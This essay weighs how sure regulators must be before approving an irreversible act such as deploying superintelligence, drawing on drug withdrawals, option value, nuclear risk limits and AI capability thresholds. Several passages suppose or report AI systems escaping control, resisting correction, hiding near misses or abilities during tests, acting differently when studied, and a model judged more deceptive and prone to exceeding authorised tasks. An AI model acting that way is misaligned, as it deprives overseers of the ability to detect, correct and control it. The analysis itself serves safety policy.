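Drug regulators rely on errors surfacing after approval. *Timing of New Black Box Warnings and Withdrawals for Prescription Medications* (Lasser, Allen and colleagues, 2002) followed 548 drugs approved in the United States between 1975 and 1999. Companies withdrew 16 of them for safety reasons, and 45 received the most serious type of warning label. The study estimated that a new drug had a 20% chance of one or the other within 25 years. Half of these changes came within seven years of the drug's introduction, and half of the withdrawals came within two.

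Seven years is about the half-life of an error that surfaces at 10% a year, the slower rate in the table. But many of these dangers were discovered because large numbers of people took the drugs. By the rule of three, a trial of 3,000 patients with no cases of a side effect shows only that it affects at most about one in 1,000 people, which could still mean 1,000 cases among a million users. If the regulator had kept the drug off the market for seven years without further trials, it would have learned very little about that side effect.

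Aviation regulators can act faster. Boeing estimated that the batteries in its 787 airliner would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours. Raju notes that it happened twice in the first 52,000 hours, almost 400 times as often as predicted. Regulators grounded the fleet in January 2013, about 15 months after the first passenger flight and before anyone had died, and Boeing changed the battery system.

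The power to withdraw a licence also limits the harm from a wrong approval. Suppose a product has a 5% chance of being unsafe, in which case it would injure 100 people a year. If regulators discover the danger and withdraw the product after five years on average, the expected number of injuries is 25. If they can't withdraw it and people use it for 50 years, the expected number is 250. When a single use could cause all the harm, withdrawing the product afterwards prevents none of it.

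It is misleading to borrow an approval standard from medicine or aviation for an irreversible act, because approvals in those fields can be withdrawn. A drug regulator can accept moderately strong evidence because its first approval is provisional and doctors' reports provide more evidence later. A country can also shut down reactors it has licensed, as Japan did with all of its reactors after Fukushima. Approval of an irreversible act has to rest entirely on evidence gathered before the act.

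### Rudner's argument

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how much evidence scientists need before accepting a hypothesis is partly a question about values. He reasoned that scientists accept or reject hypotheses as part of their work, but evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so they must decide when it is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. He thought people should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction.

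One simple version of the idea compares the costs of the two possible mistakes. Approval has the lower expected cost when confidence in safety exceeds:

cost of a wrong approval / (cost of a wrong approval + cost of a wrong refusal)

If selling a bad batch of buckles costs £1,000 and scrapping a good one also costs £1,000, the manufacturer should sell whenever it is more than 50% sure that the batch is good. If selling a poisoned batch of medicine would do £1 million of harm and scrapping a good batch costs £1,000, the manufacturer needs to be 99.9% sure that the batch is good before selling it.

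Richard Jeffrey objected in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists can report a probability instead of accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, and leave the decision and its value judgements to whoever has to act on it. For example, a scientist who tests a batch of vaccine may not know whether it is for children or for animals, and no single standard of evidence would suit both uses.

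Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 99% accepts the hypothesis that the probability is 99%, and so still has to decide whether the evidence for that number is good enough. Jeffrey denied that stating a degree of belief involves accepting a further hypothesis. But in practice scientists have to stop checking at some point, and a team that knows its figure will determine whether a dangerous experiment goes ahead has reason to check for longer than a team estimating defects in buckles.

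Jeffrey's division of labour still has an advantage for regulators, who can apply their own risk limit if experts give them a probability. A report that a system is "safe" doesn't show how much risk the experts considered acceptable. The Statement on Superintelligence asks for a consensus that development will proceed safely, so the scientists who joined that consensus would be choosing the limit as well as judging the evidence.

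A regulator may be unable to reach the required confidence. If a wrong approval would do a million times as much harm as a wrong refusal, the formula requires 99.9999% confidence. But in the waiting model where a fifth of errors show only on deployment, confidence never rises above about 99%, however long the regulator waits.

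## What irreversibility adds to a decision

The cost formula based on Rudner's argument compares approving an activity with refusing it. A regulator can often wait instead, learn more and decide later. Waiting usually keeps both options open, but if an approval is irreversible, the regulator can't use what it learns later to reverse it.

Every decision is irreversible in a trivial sense. As Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, a couple who spend July in Greece can never spend that July anywhere else. Irreversibility also matters little when the loss is small. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but preventing it doesn't require a special principle.

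### Three meanings of "irreversible"

Calling a serious decision irreversible can mean that the harm cannot be repaired, that the choice cannot be withdrawn, or that people lose the ability to learn from the mistake and correct it. A decision can be irreversible in one of these senses but not the others. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier state, or if what people can do is not enough. Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, calls a technology reversible only if society can both stop using it and undo its bad effects.

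| | Can people repair the harm? | Can they withdraw the choice? | Can they still learn and correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dam in a canyon | Partly | Yes, at a high cost | Yes |
| Extinct species | No | No | Yes, for other species |
| Released organism | Perhaps | No, once it breeds in the wild | Yes |
| Uncontrollable AI | Depends on what it does | No | No |

*The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (1972) gives a hydroelectric project in the Grand Canyon as an example of losing a whole environment. A government that regretted such a dam could remove it, but that might not restore what the reservoir had destroyed. By contrast, a company that releases a modified fish can't recall it once it breeds in the wild, but the fish may turn out to be harmless.

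Sunstein argues that people regard the extinction of a species as different in kind from losing money, so no payment makes up for it. But people who let tigers die out could still protect elephants, and a regulator who regretted releasing the fish could refuse the next application. An AI system that had escaped human control might take away this ability to learn from a mistake and choose differently. It could kill everyone, or it could resist correction, leaving people unable to fix what had gone wrong even if they understood it exactly.

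Irreversibility is a matter of degree, and a choice can become harder to reverse over time. Bergen examines how adopting a technology can gradually lock a society into it, using the nuclear programmes of India, France and the United States as cases. Something similar could happen with an AI system, even one that never resisted being shut down. Its operators could switch it off easily in the first week, but perhaps not after hospitals and power grids depended on it.

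### Option value

Two 1974 papers showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours irreversible choices too often. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* considered whether to preserve a redwood forest or let loggers clear it. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* considered whether to destroy public forests to build a ring road around Paris. That analysis replaced each uncertain future benefit with its average, so it ignored the chance to decide later with better information.

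Suppose that clearing a forest now would earn 10 this decade and that the cleared land would be worth 70 in the next. If the forest survives, it will be worth either 100 or 20 in the next decade, with equal probability, and people will know which before that decade begins. The usual method uses the average of those two values, 60, which is less than 70, so people following it would clear the forest now, for a total of 80. But people who wait can keep the forest if it is worth 100 and clear it if it is worth 20. Their expected return is the average of 100 and 70, which is 85, so they should wait.

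Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the value of keeping the choice open as:

option value = E[max(preserve, develop)] − max(E[preserve], E[develop])

E means the expected value. The first term is what people can expect if they learn the facts before choosing, and the second is what they can expect if they choose using only averages. In the example, the option value is 85 − 70, or 15. The option value can never be negative, because someone who learns more can still make the choice they would have made without the new information. It doesn't depend on risk aversion, so even a regulator who cared only about averages should count it.

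Waiting has this value only if people learn something in the meantime. OECD guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to learn as a separate condition, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility.

### A deployment with a 5% chance of catastrophe

Suppose that safely deploying an AI system is worth 10, a catastrophe is worth −100, and never deploying is worth 0. The chance of catastrophe from deploying is 5%. The developer can deploy now or wait for a test that identifies every unsafe system. Waiting subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome.

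- Deploying now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.
- Waiting for the test is worth 0.95 × 10 − 1 = 8.5.

The test is worth 5 before subtracting the cost of waiting, since it avoids a 5% chance of losing 100. If operators could shut down an unsafe system after it had done only 10 worth of harm, deploying now would be worth 9, and the developer shouldn't wait even for a perfect test.

Real tests miss things. If the test catches a share *s* of unsafe systems and never fails a safe one, waiting is worth:

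0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × (1 − *s*) × 100 − 1 = 3.5 + 5*s*

This exceeds 4.5 only if *s* is more than 20%. False alarms raise the requirement. If the test also fails 10% of safe systems, and the developer never deploys a system that fails, the test has to catch at least 39% of the unsafe ones.

A test can be worth waiting for even if it leaves most of the danger. After a system passes a test that catches 20% of unsafe cases, the chance of catastrophe is still about 4%. A worse catastrophe also requires a better test. If the loss from a catastrophe were 1,000, deploying now would be worth −40.5, so the developer would have to compare waiting with never deploying. The test would then have to catch at least 83% of unsafe systems to be worth waiting for.

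If more than 80% of the unsafe cases in the original example would become apparent only after deployment, no earlier test could catch the 20% needed to justify the wait. In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier uses the release of genetically modified organisms to illustrate an extreme version, in which people can get new information only by making the irreversible commitment. The argument for waiting can then disappear.

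The 1974 result also concerns all-or-nothing choices. When people can choose how much to do, uncertainty isn't always a reason for caution. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found that uncertainty justifies an immediate cut in the use of a possibly toxic substance only under conditions they call restrictive but plausible.

All these calculations put the benefit and the catastrophe on a single scale. Sunstein says many people think the loss of a species is different in kind. Someone who thinks that about the catastrophe would reject the figure of 100, and no test result would settle that disagreement.

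### Learning from accidents

The limits for reactors and aircraft allow for some accidents, and regulators expect to learn from each one. Bergen explains that this learning is hard to replace because simulations and laboratory tests can't reproduce every circumstance in which people will use a technology, such as an earthquake followed by a tsunami. People therefore discover some dangers only after they introduce the technology. He draws on the view that new technologies are experiments on society, and that people should run these experiments in a way that lets them learn from the results and stop if necessary.

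Suppose the world has 400 reactors, and a hidden flaw gives each one a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious accident every year. Over 40 years, we would expect eight accidents. If engineers find the flaw after the first accident and make every reactor ten times safer, we would expect only about 1.7. An approval based on a poor estimate does limited damage here because learning prevents most of the accidents, and an accident at one reactor usually leaves the others intact.

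But learning doesn't prevent the first accident, which in this example happens after five years on average and is almost certain within 40. If nobody could recover from that accident, the repair would never happen.

People can sometimes learn the same lesson from near misses, with less harm, as they did from the Boeing 787's smoking batteries. Weaker AI systems could give similar warnings if they fail in the same ways as stronger ones. But a system that was trying to escape control would have a reason to hide its near misses.

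### The costs of waiting

Waiting also causes irreversible losses. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 62 million people die every year, and he thinks superintelligence could cure the diseases and reverse the ageing that kill most of them. If superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths, a one-year delay would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save as many living people as would die because of the delay.

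The old and the sick suffer most of this harm, because they are the least likely to survive until a later launch. Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of this analysis. In 2003 he showed that counting them could, in theory, justify very long delays if the delays made extinction less likely.

Another catastrophe, such as a major war or an attack with an engineered disease, could happen during the delay, and a safe superintelligence might have helped to prevent it. Bostrom adds that a pause could move development to less scrupulous groups or into secret military programmes. If computers kept improving in the meantime, AI could advance abruptly when the pause ended.

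The earlier example can include a careless rival. Suppose the rival's system has a 20% chance of catastrophe, so that its deployment is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12. If *q* is the chance that the rival deploys while the careful developer waits for the perfect test, waiting is worth:

(1 − *q*) × 9.5 − *q* × 12 − 1 = 8.5 − 21.5*q*

Deploying now is worth 4.5, so waiting is better only if *q* is below about 19%. This assumes that deploying first would stop the rival from deploying, since otherwise going first offers no protection against the rival. The rival can also make the same argument, and may be just as worried about the careful developer. If both act on it, both will deploy with less testing than either would like.

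Deaths during a delay can't be reversed, but the survivors can still end the delay. A nuclear war or a catastrophe caused by a rival could remove that ability, as could a failed deployment. Bostrom also worries that a temporary pause might become a permanent ban, or that governments would enforce it with controls that made the future more totalitarian. Either would make the decision to wait harder to reverse.

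### Comparing the two risks over time

A simple model shows how long to wait when the only aim is for humanity to survive and eventually deploy superintelligence safely. Let *r* be the chance that deployment causes extinction, λ the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and *k* the yearly rate at which safety research reduces *r*. Deployment succeeds with probability 1 − *r*. Waiting raises this probability by *kr* a year. It also costs λ(1 − *r*) a year, which is the chance that some other disaster comes first and prevents a deployment that would have succeeded. The two are equal when:

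*r* = λ/(λ + *k*)

It is better to wait while the risk of deployment is above this level. Bostrom attributes the underlying rule to Binder (2021), who found that the best time to deploy is when the proportional rate of improvement in safety equals the background danger.

Bostrom's own model instead counts years of life for people now alive. If *m*₀ is a person's yearly chance of death before a successful launch and *m*₁ is the chance afterwards, the same reasoning gives *r* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*). He assumes an average of 40 remaining years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, so *m*₀ is 2.5%. The table is for a starting risk of 30% that research is assumed to reduce by 10% a year.

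| Yearly danger while waiting | Deploy once the risk falls to | Time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% chance of extinction | 1% | 34 years |
| 1% chance of extinction | 9% | 12 years |
| 2.5% chance of death for each person | 19% | 4 years |

In the first row, waiting raises the chance of eventual success from 70% to about 96%. In the last row, most of the urgency comes from ordinary deaths, which don't threaten humanity as a whole.

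The answer also depends on how fast safety research progresses. Fast research soon lowers the risk enough to deploy, but if research is very slow, waiting achieves little. With a background danger of 0.1% a year and research that reduced the risk by only 0.1% a year, immediate deployment would be the best choice under the model, despite a 30% chance of killing everyone. This result depends on the assumption that the background danger will last forever unless superintelligence removes it. If people could reduce the danger of war or disease by other means, there would be more reason to wait. Bostrom similarly finds that longer delays would be worthwhile if a medical breakthrough greatly extended life.

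Nobody has measured λ or *k* for this decision, and *k* probably wouldn't stay constant. Bostrom expects safety research to be fastest just after the system is built but before it is deployed, because developers can then study the system itself. In many of his scenarios, pausing at that point for months or a few years is better than deploying immediately.

Bostrom also models a series of tests in which a system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with a 95% risk passes only one test in 20, so a few tests would usually expose it. But a system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80%, so a pass barely distinguishes them. The developer should launch early if the tests go well and late if they go badly. Bostrom notes that the value of testing depends on whether decision-makers will act on the results. If a company would deploy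 regardless of the results, it would lose the benefits of launching earlier and gain no option value.

### The precautionary principle

Governments have written concern about irreversible harm into law through the precautionary principle. The Rio Declaration of 1992 applies it to "threats of serious or irreversible damage" and bars states from using a lack of scientific certainty to justify delaying cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and environmentalists issued in 1998, is stronger. It recommends precautions even when nobody has fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

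Sunstein called the strong version "literally paralyzing" in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). Every option carries some risk, including doing nothing, so a rule against creating risks forbids all of them. A country that rejects nuclear power as too dangerous may burn more coal and warm the climate. The same rule would forbid both deploying superintelligence, because it might kill everyone, and banning it, because people would die of diseases it might have cured.

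Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems workable only because people notice some risks and overlook others. People mind a loss more than a missed gain of the same size, and they tend to assume that nature is safe and new technology isn't. They may also focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how likely it is. These habits could explain why someone sees the danger of a new machine more clearly than the deaths it might prevent, but they don't show that the danger is small.

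The Rio version avoids the paralysis because it requires only cost-effective measures, but it doesn't indicate how much to spend on them. In 2008 Sunstein defended a narrower principle based on option value, which says that regulators facing an uncertain and irreversible harm should pay extra to keep their options open while they learn more. Judge Richard Posner made this argument about climate change, describing modest early cuts in emissions as buying an option to slow warming more cheaply later.

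Precautions can be irreversible too. A country that closes its coal plants can't recover the money it spent replacing them, and some economists have concluded that uncertainty therefore favours investing less in cutting emissions until more is known. Sunstein quotes Fisher as saying that it is not clear in the abstract whether irreversibility favours acting early or waiting. Sunstein thinks the answer depends on how likely and how large the losses are on every side, and he judged that for climate change they favoured acting early.

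For superintelligence, option value favours waiting if research would reveal dangers before deployment and people are likely to keep the ability to choose in the meantime. The Statement on Superintelligence puts the burden of proof on developers, much as the Wingspread Declaration does. By Sunstein's reasoning, supporters of a ban would also have to estimate the chance that a secret project would finish first, and what governments would have to do to stop it.

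## Risk limits proposed and used for advanced AI

The Statement on Superintelligence gives no number for acceptable risk, but Stuart Russell, who signed it, has proposed one. He argues that if people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Whitworth's *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* quotes his conclusion that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". That ratio fits a 10% chance of extinction spread over a century, or about 0.1% a year. If the 10% chance applied to a single year, the ratio would be 10 million to 100 million.

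In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), Russell asks companies to prove that they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control to one in 100 million, "in line with nuclear reactor requirements". This is stricter than the same limit on extinction, because people might survive a loss of control. He also asked governments to set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence, according to NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*.

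### Checking the nuclear figure

Nuclear regulators' general limits on meltdowns are looser than one in ten million. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is 1,000 times looser, at one in 10,000 per reactor per year, and even the strictest national limits, in India and the Netherlands, are one in a million. India does use one in ten million as its limit on large releases from faults inside the plant, and Indian officials claimed it as the accident rate for the reactors at Kudankulam. Worldwide, core damage has occurred at a rate of at least one per 5,000 reactor-years.

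A reactor limit also applies to one reactor at a time, while Russell's limit for extinction has to cover all the world's AI systems combined. If each of the world's 440 reactors had a one in ten million chance of a meltdown each year, the yearly chance of a meltdown at any of them would be about 1 in 23,000.

If we replace his nuclear figure with the American benchmark and keep the rest of his reasoning, the limit on extinction becomes one in 100,000 to one in a million a year, which is much easier for developers to meet. But the rest of his reasoning is already generous to them, because he makes the limit for extinction only 10 to 100 times stricter than the limit for a meltdown, although most meltdowns kill few people or none and extinction would kill about eight billion. The expected number of deaths per year is 80 at a limit of one in 100 million and 80,000 at one in 100,000.

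Russell gave a separate reason for his number when he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that the risk should be no worse than the background risk "from asteroids and so on", and that people would accept something closer to one in 100 million a year. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs struck about 66 million years ago, so one in 100 million is a reasonable order of magnitude for the yearly risk of an impact that size.

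This argument doesn't depend on what nuclear regulators do, but it still needs a reason for letting a company add up to as much risk as already exists naturally, which would double the total. The NRC's health objectives allow a reactor to add only 0.1% to the risks its neighbours already face. Applying the same percentage to AI would give a limit of one in 100 billion a year.

### The Compton constant

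Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants developers to calculate the risk before anyone argues about the limit. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, defines the "Compton constant" as the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. The name refers to Arthur Compton's reported limit on the risk of igniting the atmosphere, which the paper gives as 3 in 100,000, ten times the figure in Pearl Buck's interview.

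In The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025), Tegmark argues that it isn't enough for companies to say "we feel good about it". He thinks governments would find the political will for global safety rules if several companies calculated the constant and agreed on the result. He put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%. The paper tests oversight in simplified games between language models and doesn't establish a figure. According to the paper, the method would have to be applied in more realistic settings before the result could serve as an estimate for real systems.

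The paper also points out that the risk accumulates if people have to keep control repeatedly, as it does over a reactor's working life. With a 1% chance of failure each year, the chance of keeping control throughout falls to one half after 69 years. With a 1% chance each month, it falls to one half in less than six years. A company could therefore report a low Compton constant for each new system and still create a large risk by releasing systems often.

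The Compton constant is an estimate, so an approval rule based on it would still need a limit and a confidence level. Agreement between companies' estimates would add little confidence if they all used the same method, because they could all make the same mistake. Koessler and colleagues' warning about artificially low estimates also applies, because a high estimate could block a company's own product.

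### Calling 10% unacceptable

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies the danger of superintelligence, argue that a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable wherever the exact limit lies. Their proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, points out that governments already strictly control nuclear power and other industries for risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

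This argument can hold even if the estimate is much too high. If the true chance of extinction were 1,000 times lower, at one in 10,000, the expected number of deaths would still be 800,000. Rejecting the conclusion requires arguing that the risk is many orders of magnitude smaller than estimated, or that the benefits justify taking it.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that would ban training AI models with more than 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²². They acknowledge that nobody knows how much computation would produce a dangerous system, so they chose a cautious figure. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had already taken about four times the proposed maximum. The gap between existing models and superintelligence would serve as a safety margin in the loose sense, but better training methods would shrink it by getting more ability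 from the same computation. The agreement would therefore also restrict some research.

The halt would last until developers could prevent the catastrophe, possibly for decades. Like the Statement, the proposal by Scher and colleagues doesn't specify a probability at which the halt should end.

### Extending existing limits to extinction

One way to find a stricter limit is to extend a rule for accidents that kill many people to one that kills everyone alive. Britain's basic level for a nuclear accident that kills 100 people is one in 100,000 a year. Eight billion deaths is 80 million times as many, so if the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths (a slope of −1), the limit becomes one in 8 trillion a year. The Dutch nuclear rule, 0.001 divided by the square of the number of deaths, gives about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year, or one in 6 × 10²².

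| Rule extended to 8 billion deaths | Yearly limit | Expected deaths a year at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's proposal, for comparison | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion | 80 to 8 |
| British line for chemical sites | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |
| British basic level for nuclear sites | 1 in 8 trillion | 0.001 |
| British objective for nuclear sites | 1 in 800 trillion | 0.00001 |
| Dutch nuclear rule | 1 in 6 × 10²² | About 10⁻¹³ |

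Russell's proposal, which he presents as very demanding, is between 8,000 and 80,000 times looser than the British basic level extended in this way.

Neither nuclear rule was designed for such a calculation. The British level is a single point, and the slope of −1 comes from the line for chemical sites. That level may also change, because *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), is a draft new edition of the principles that contain it. The Dutch rule applies to a single plant in a country of about 18 million people, and counts only deaths from high doses of radiation. Applying it to eight billion deaths means extending the line to more than 400 times the population of the Netherlands.

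The limit also depends on which country's rule we start from. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Extending those two figures to 8 billion deaths at a slope of −1 gives limits of one in 8 trillion and one in 800 quadrillion. These limits differ by a factor of 100,000 only because the starting figures do, and a steeper slope would lower both.

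No risk assessment could show that an AI system met any of the extended limits because, by Ord and colleagues' reasoning, the chance of a flaw in the assessment would be far greater than the limit itself. A regulator who adopted one of these limits would in effect ban any system whose designers couldn't show that the catastrophe was physically impossible. The calculation is more useful as a check on consistency. Someone who supports the British or Dutch rule for reactors but would accept a 1% chance of extinction from AI has to explain why the reasons behind that rule don't apply to a bigger accident.

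### Applying a yearly limit to one deployment

These limits are all yearly, but a developer would be seeking approval for a single action. Suppose a regulator adopts Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year, and all the danger from a new system comes at launch. If the launch gets one year's allowance, its limit is one in 100 million. If the developer expects to run the system for a century and may use all 100 years' allowance at launch, the limit is one in a million. If 20 developers each launch a system that year and must split one year's allowance equally, each gets one in 2 billion.

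The regulator also has to choose the period over which to count harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest that 12 months might suit AI companies because it matches the business cycle, but note that building a biological weapon could take several years and would fall outside that period. A 12-month rule would also assign zero risk to a system that spends three years gaining people's trust before it acts against them.

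### Published estimates of catastrophe

Most estimates that people compare with these limits are between 10% and 50%. In Gardels, *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition* (July 2026), Russell says AI company leaders put the chance of extinction at "10, 20, 25, even 50%" if they succeed in building AI as capable as people. The table adds some individual figures to those from Hinton, Hubinger and Amodei. Whitworth reports Pichai's and Musk's estimates, and Scher and colleagues report Bengio's and the survey's. Christiano's come from *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, by If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies.

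| Source of the estimate | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai, head of Google | AI causes catastrophic harm to humanity | 10% |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | The same | 20% |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | AI "turns out catastrophic" | 20% |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | Most people die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Paul Christiano, 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
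| Survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 2023 | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI outperforms people at every task | 38% of respondents gave at least 10% |

Christiano's estimate for the same ten years more than doubles when he includes disasters that most people survive, so the choice of event matters a great deal. The survey's 38% is the share of respondents who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, not the chance itself. The other 62% put it below 10%. Some experts would put the risk far lower. Engels and colleagues report that Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, considers the chance of losing control negligible.

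These figures are personal judgements, not the results of anything like a nuclear risk assessment. Asked under oath whether there was a scientifically reliable way to calculate the risk of extinction, Russell said it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how the systems work. He described one 25% estimate as its author's "best guess". Who that author is remains uncertain, because PC Gamer names the economist Daron Acemoglu, while Whitworth and Axios attribute a 25% estimate to Amodei.

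A guess can still matter to a decision. Suppose a regulator is 99.9% sure that the risk of extinction is zero and gives the remaining 0.1% probability to the 10% estimate being right. The overall risk is then one in 10,000, which is 10,000 times Russell's limit of one in 100 million. To meet that limit, the regulator would have to give the 10% estimate a probability of no more than one in ten million.

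Anyone could use this reasoning to block any project. If someone claimed without evidence that a new telescope had a 10% chance of ending the world, giving that claim a weight of one in 1,000 would be enough to stop the telescope. So the regulator needs a reason to take these particular guesses seriously. One reason is that several come from people who build the systems and would profit from calling them safe. But company leaders might also benefit from making their products sound powerful, and Russell thinks they are signalling to governments that someone else has to stop the race.

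### Capability thresholds

Because the estimates are so unreliable, AI companies mostly base their decisions on what a system can do. Their policies require stronger safeguards when a system reaches a capability threshold, such as the ability to give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, but they could define these thresholds by capability instead of probability.

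A model's capabilities are easier to test than the risk it poses, but they are only one cause of that risk. The danger from a model that can help make a weapon also depends on how many people want such a weapon, whether they can access the model, and how well society could respond. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that companies had mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to a disaster, and less about how likely that was. They argue that companies should first choose a risk limit and then use it to help set the capability threshold.

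Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most a one in 10,000 chance per year of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. It estimates that 20 groups a year will try to use the model for such an attack and that its safeguards will stop 90% of them, so two groups a year will get help. To stay within the limit, the model may raise each of these groups' chance of success by at most one in 20,000. The company therefore sets its threshold at the level of ability that would raise the chance by that amount. If better safeguards stopped 99% of the groups, the model could raise each remaining group's chance by up to one in 2,000.

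The calculation includes assumptions that a capability threshold alone leaves out, such as the number of groups that try. If 200 groups tried instead of 20, the risk would be ten times the limit, even if the model's test scores stayed the same. The hardest step is converting a test score into a change in a group's chance of success, because almost no data exist on real attempts.

Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in this approach. A company that must state a risk limit beforehand can't so easily decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. It can also compare different dangers on one scale. Without a common limit, its threshold for hacking might allow 100 times more expected harm than its threshold for biological weapons without anyone noticing. A risk limit also leaves the company free to invent better safeguards, whereas a list of required safeguards may soon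 be out of date.

They still recommend that risk limits inform decisions but not determine them, because the estimates are too uncertain. Crossing a limit might require the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. They suggest having a different assessor estimate each step, which makes it harder for anyone to steer the total toward a convenient number. For example, one might estimate the chance that an attacker obtains a pathogen, and another the chance that the attacker manages to release it. They also recommend a larger margin of safety when the harm is irreversible.

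This case is strongest for misuse, where people can study attackers and count attempts. It is weaker for loss of control, because the company would have to estimate how often a system would try to escape, and the system might behave differently while the company was studying it. A capability threshold has a similar weakness if the system can hide its ability in tests.

A threshold set in advance also restrains a company only if the company can't change it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a July 2026 review for the Future of Life Institute, in which reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. A company that can do this when its next model approaches a threshold can decide what is acceptable at that point rather than in advance, which Koessler and colleagues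 hoped to prevent.

### Comparison with a baseline

Companies can also judge a model by its marginal risk, the amount it adds to an existing danger. Koessler and colleagues prefer this for threats such as cyberattacks, which also happen without AI. They want the increase stated in percentage points rather than as a proportion, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

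The risk attributed to a new model depends on the baseline. Suppose the yearly chance of a devastating cyberattack was 1% before AI, existing models have raised it to 3%, and a new model would raise it to 3.5%. The new model adds 2.5 percentage points compared with a world without AI, but 0.5 compared with the present. If a regulator allows each model to add half a point to the existing risk, ten releases can add five points without any company breaking the rule.

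Limits on marginal risk work even less well if companies also count the systems they expect rivals to release. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to. For a danger that AI creates, such as a system escaping control, the natural baseline is a world without such systems, where the risk is zero. But a developer that expects a rival to launch a system with a 20% chance of causing extinction could claim that its own system, with a 10% chance, makes the world safer. Measured against the rival's system, its marginal risk is negative, so no limit on marginal risk would stop its release.

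### The European code of practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) uses capability thresholds more formally. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Those with the most advanced models agree to define measurable tiers of risk for dangers that include loss of control. They must define the tiers by what a model can do, though they may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

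A company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, and must justify its method to the EU's AI Office. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withholding it. The code sets no maximum probability of any harm. Similarly, under the American Part 53 rule for reactors, applicants propose their own measure of risk and the level they will meet.

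The code's safety margin has to allow for three kinds of error: users may find ways to get more out of a model after its release, tests may have missed some of its ability, and people may get around the safeguards. Suppose a company sets the boundary of a dangerous tier at a score of 50% on a test, and better prompting has typically raised its models' scores by ten points within a year. It could treat any model that scores above 40% as having reached the tier. This is a real margin because both numbers are scores on the same test. But it covers only the kind of improvement the company has seen before, and it doesn't show whether 50% was the right boundary.

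### Who has to prove what

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to its authorised tasks. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

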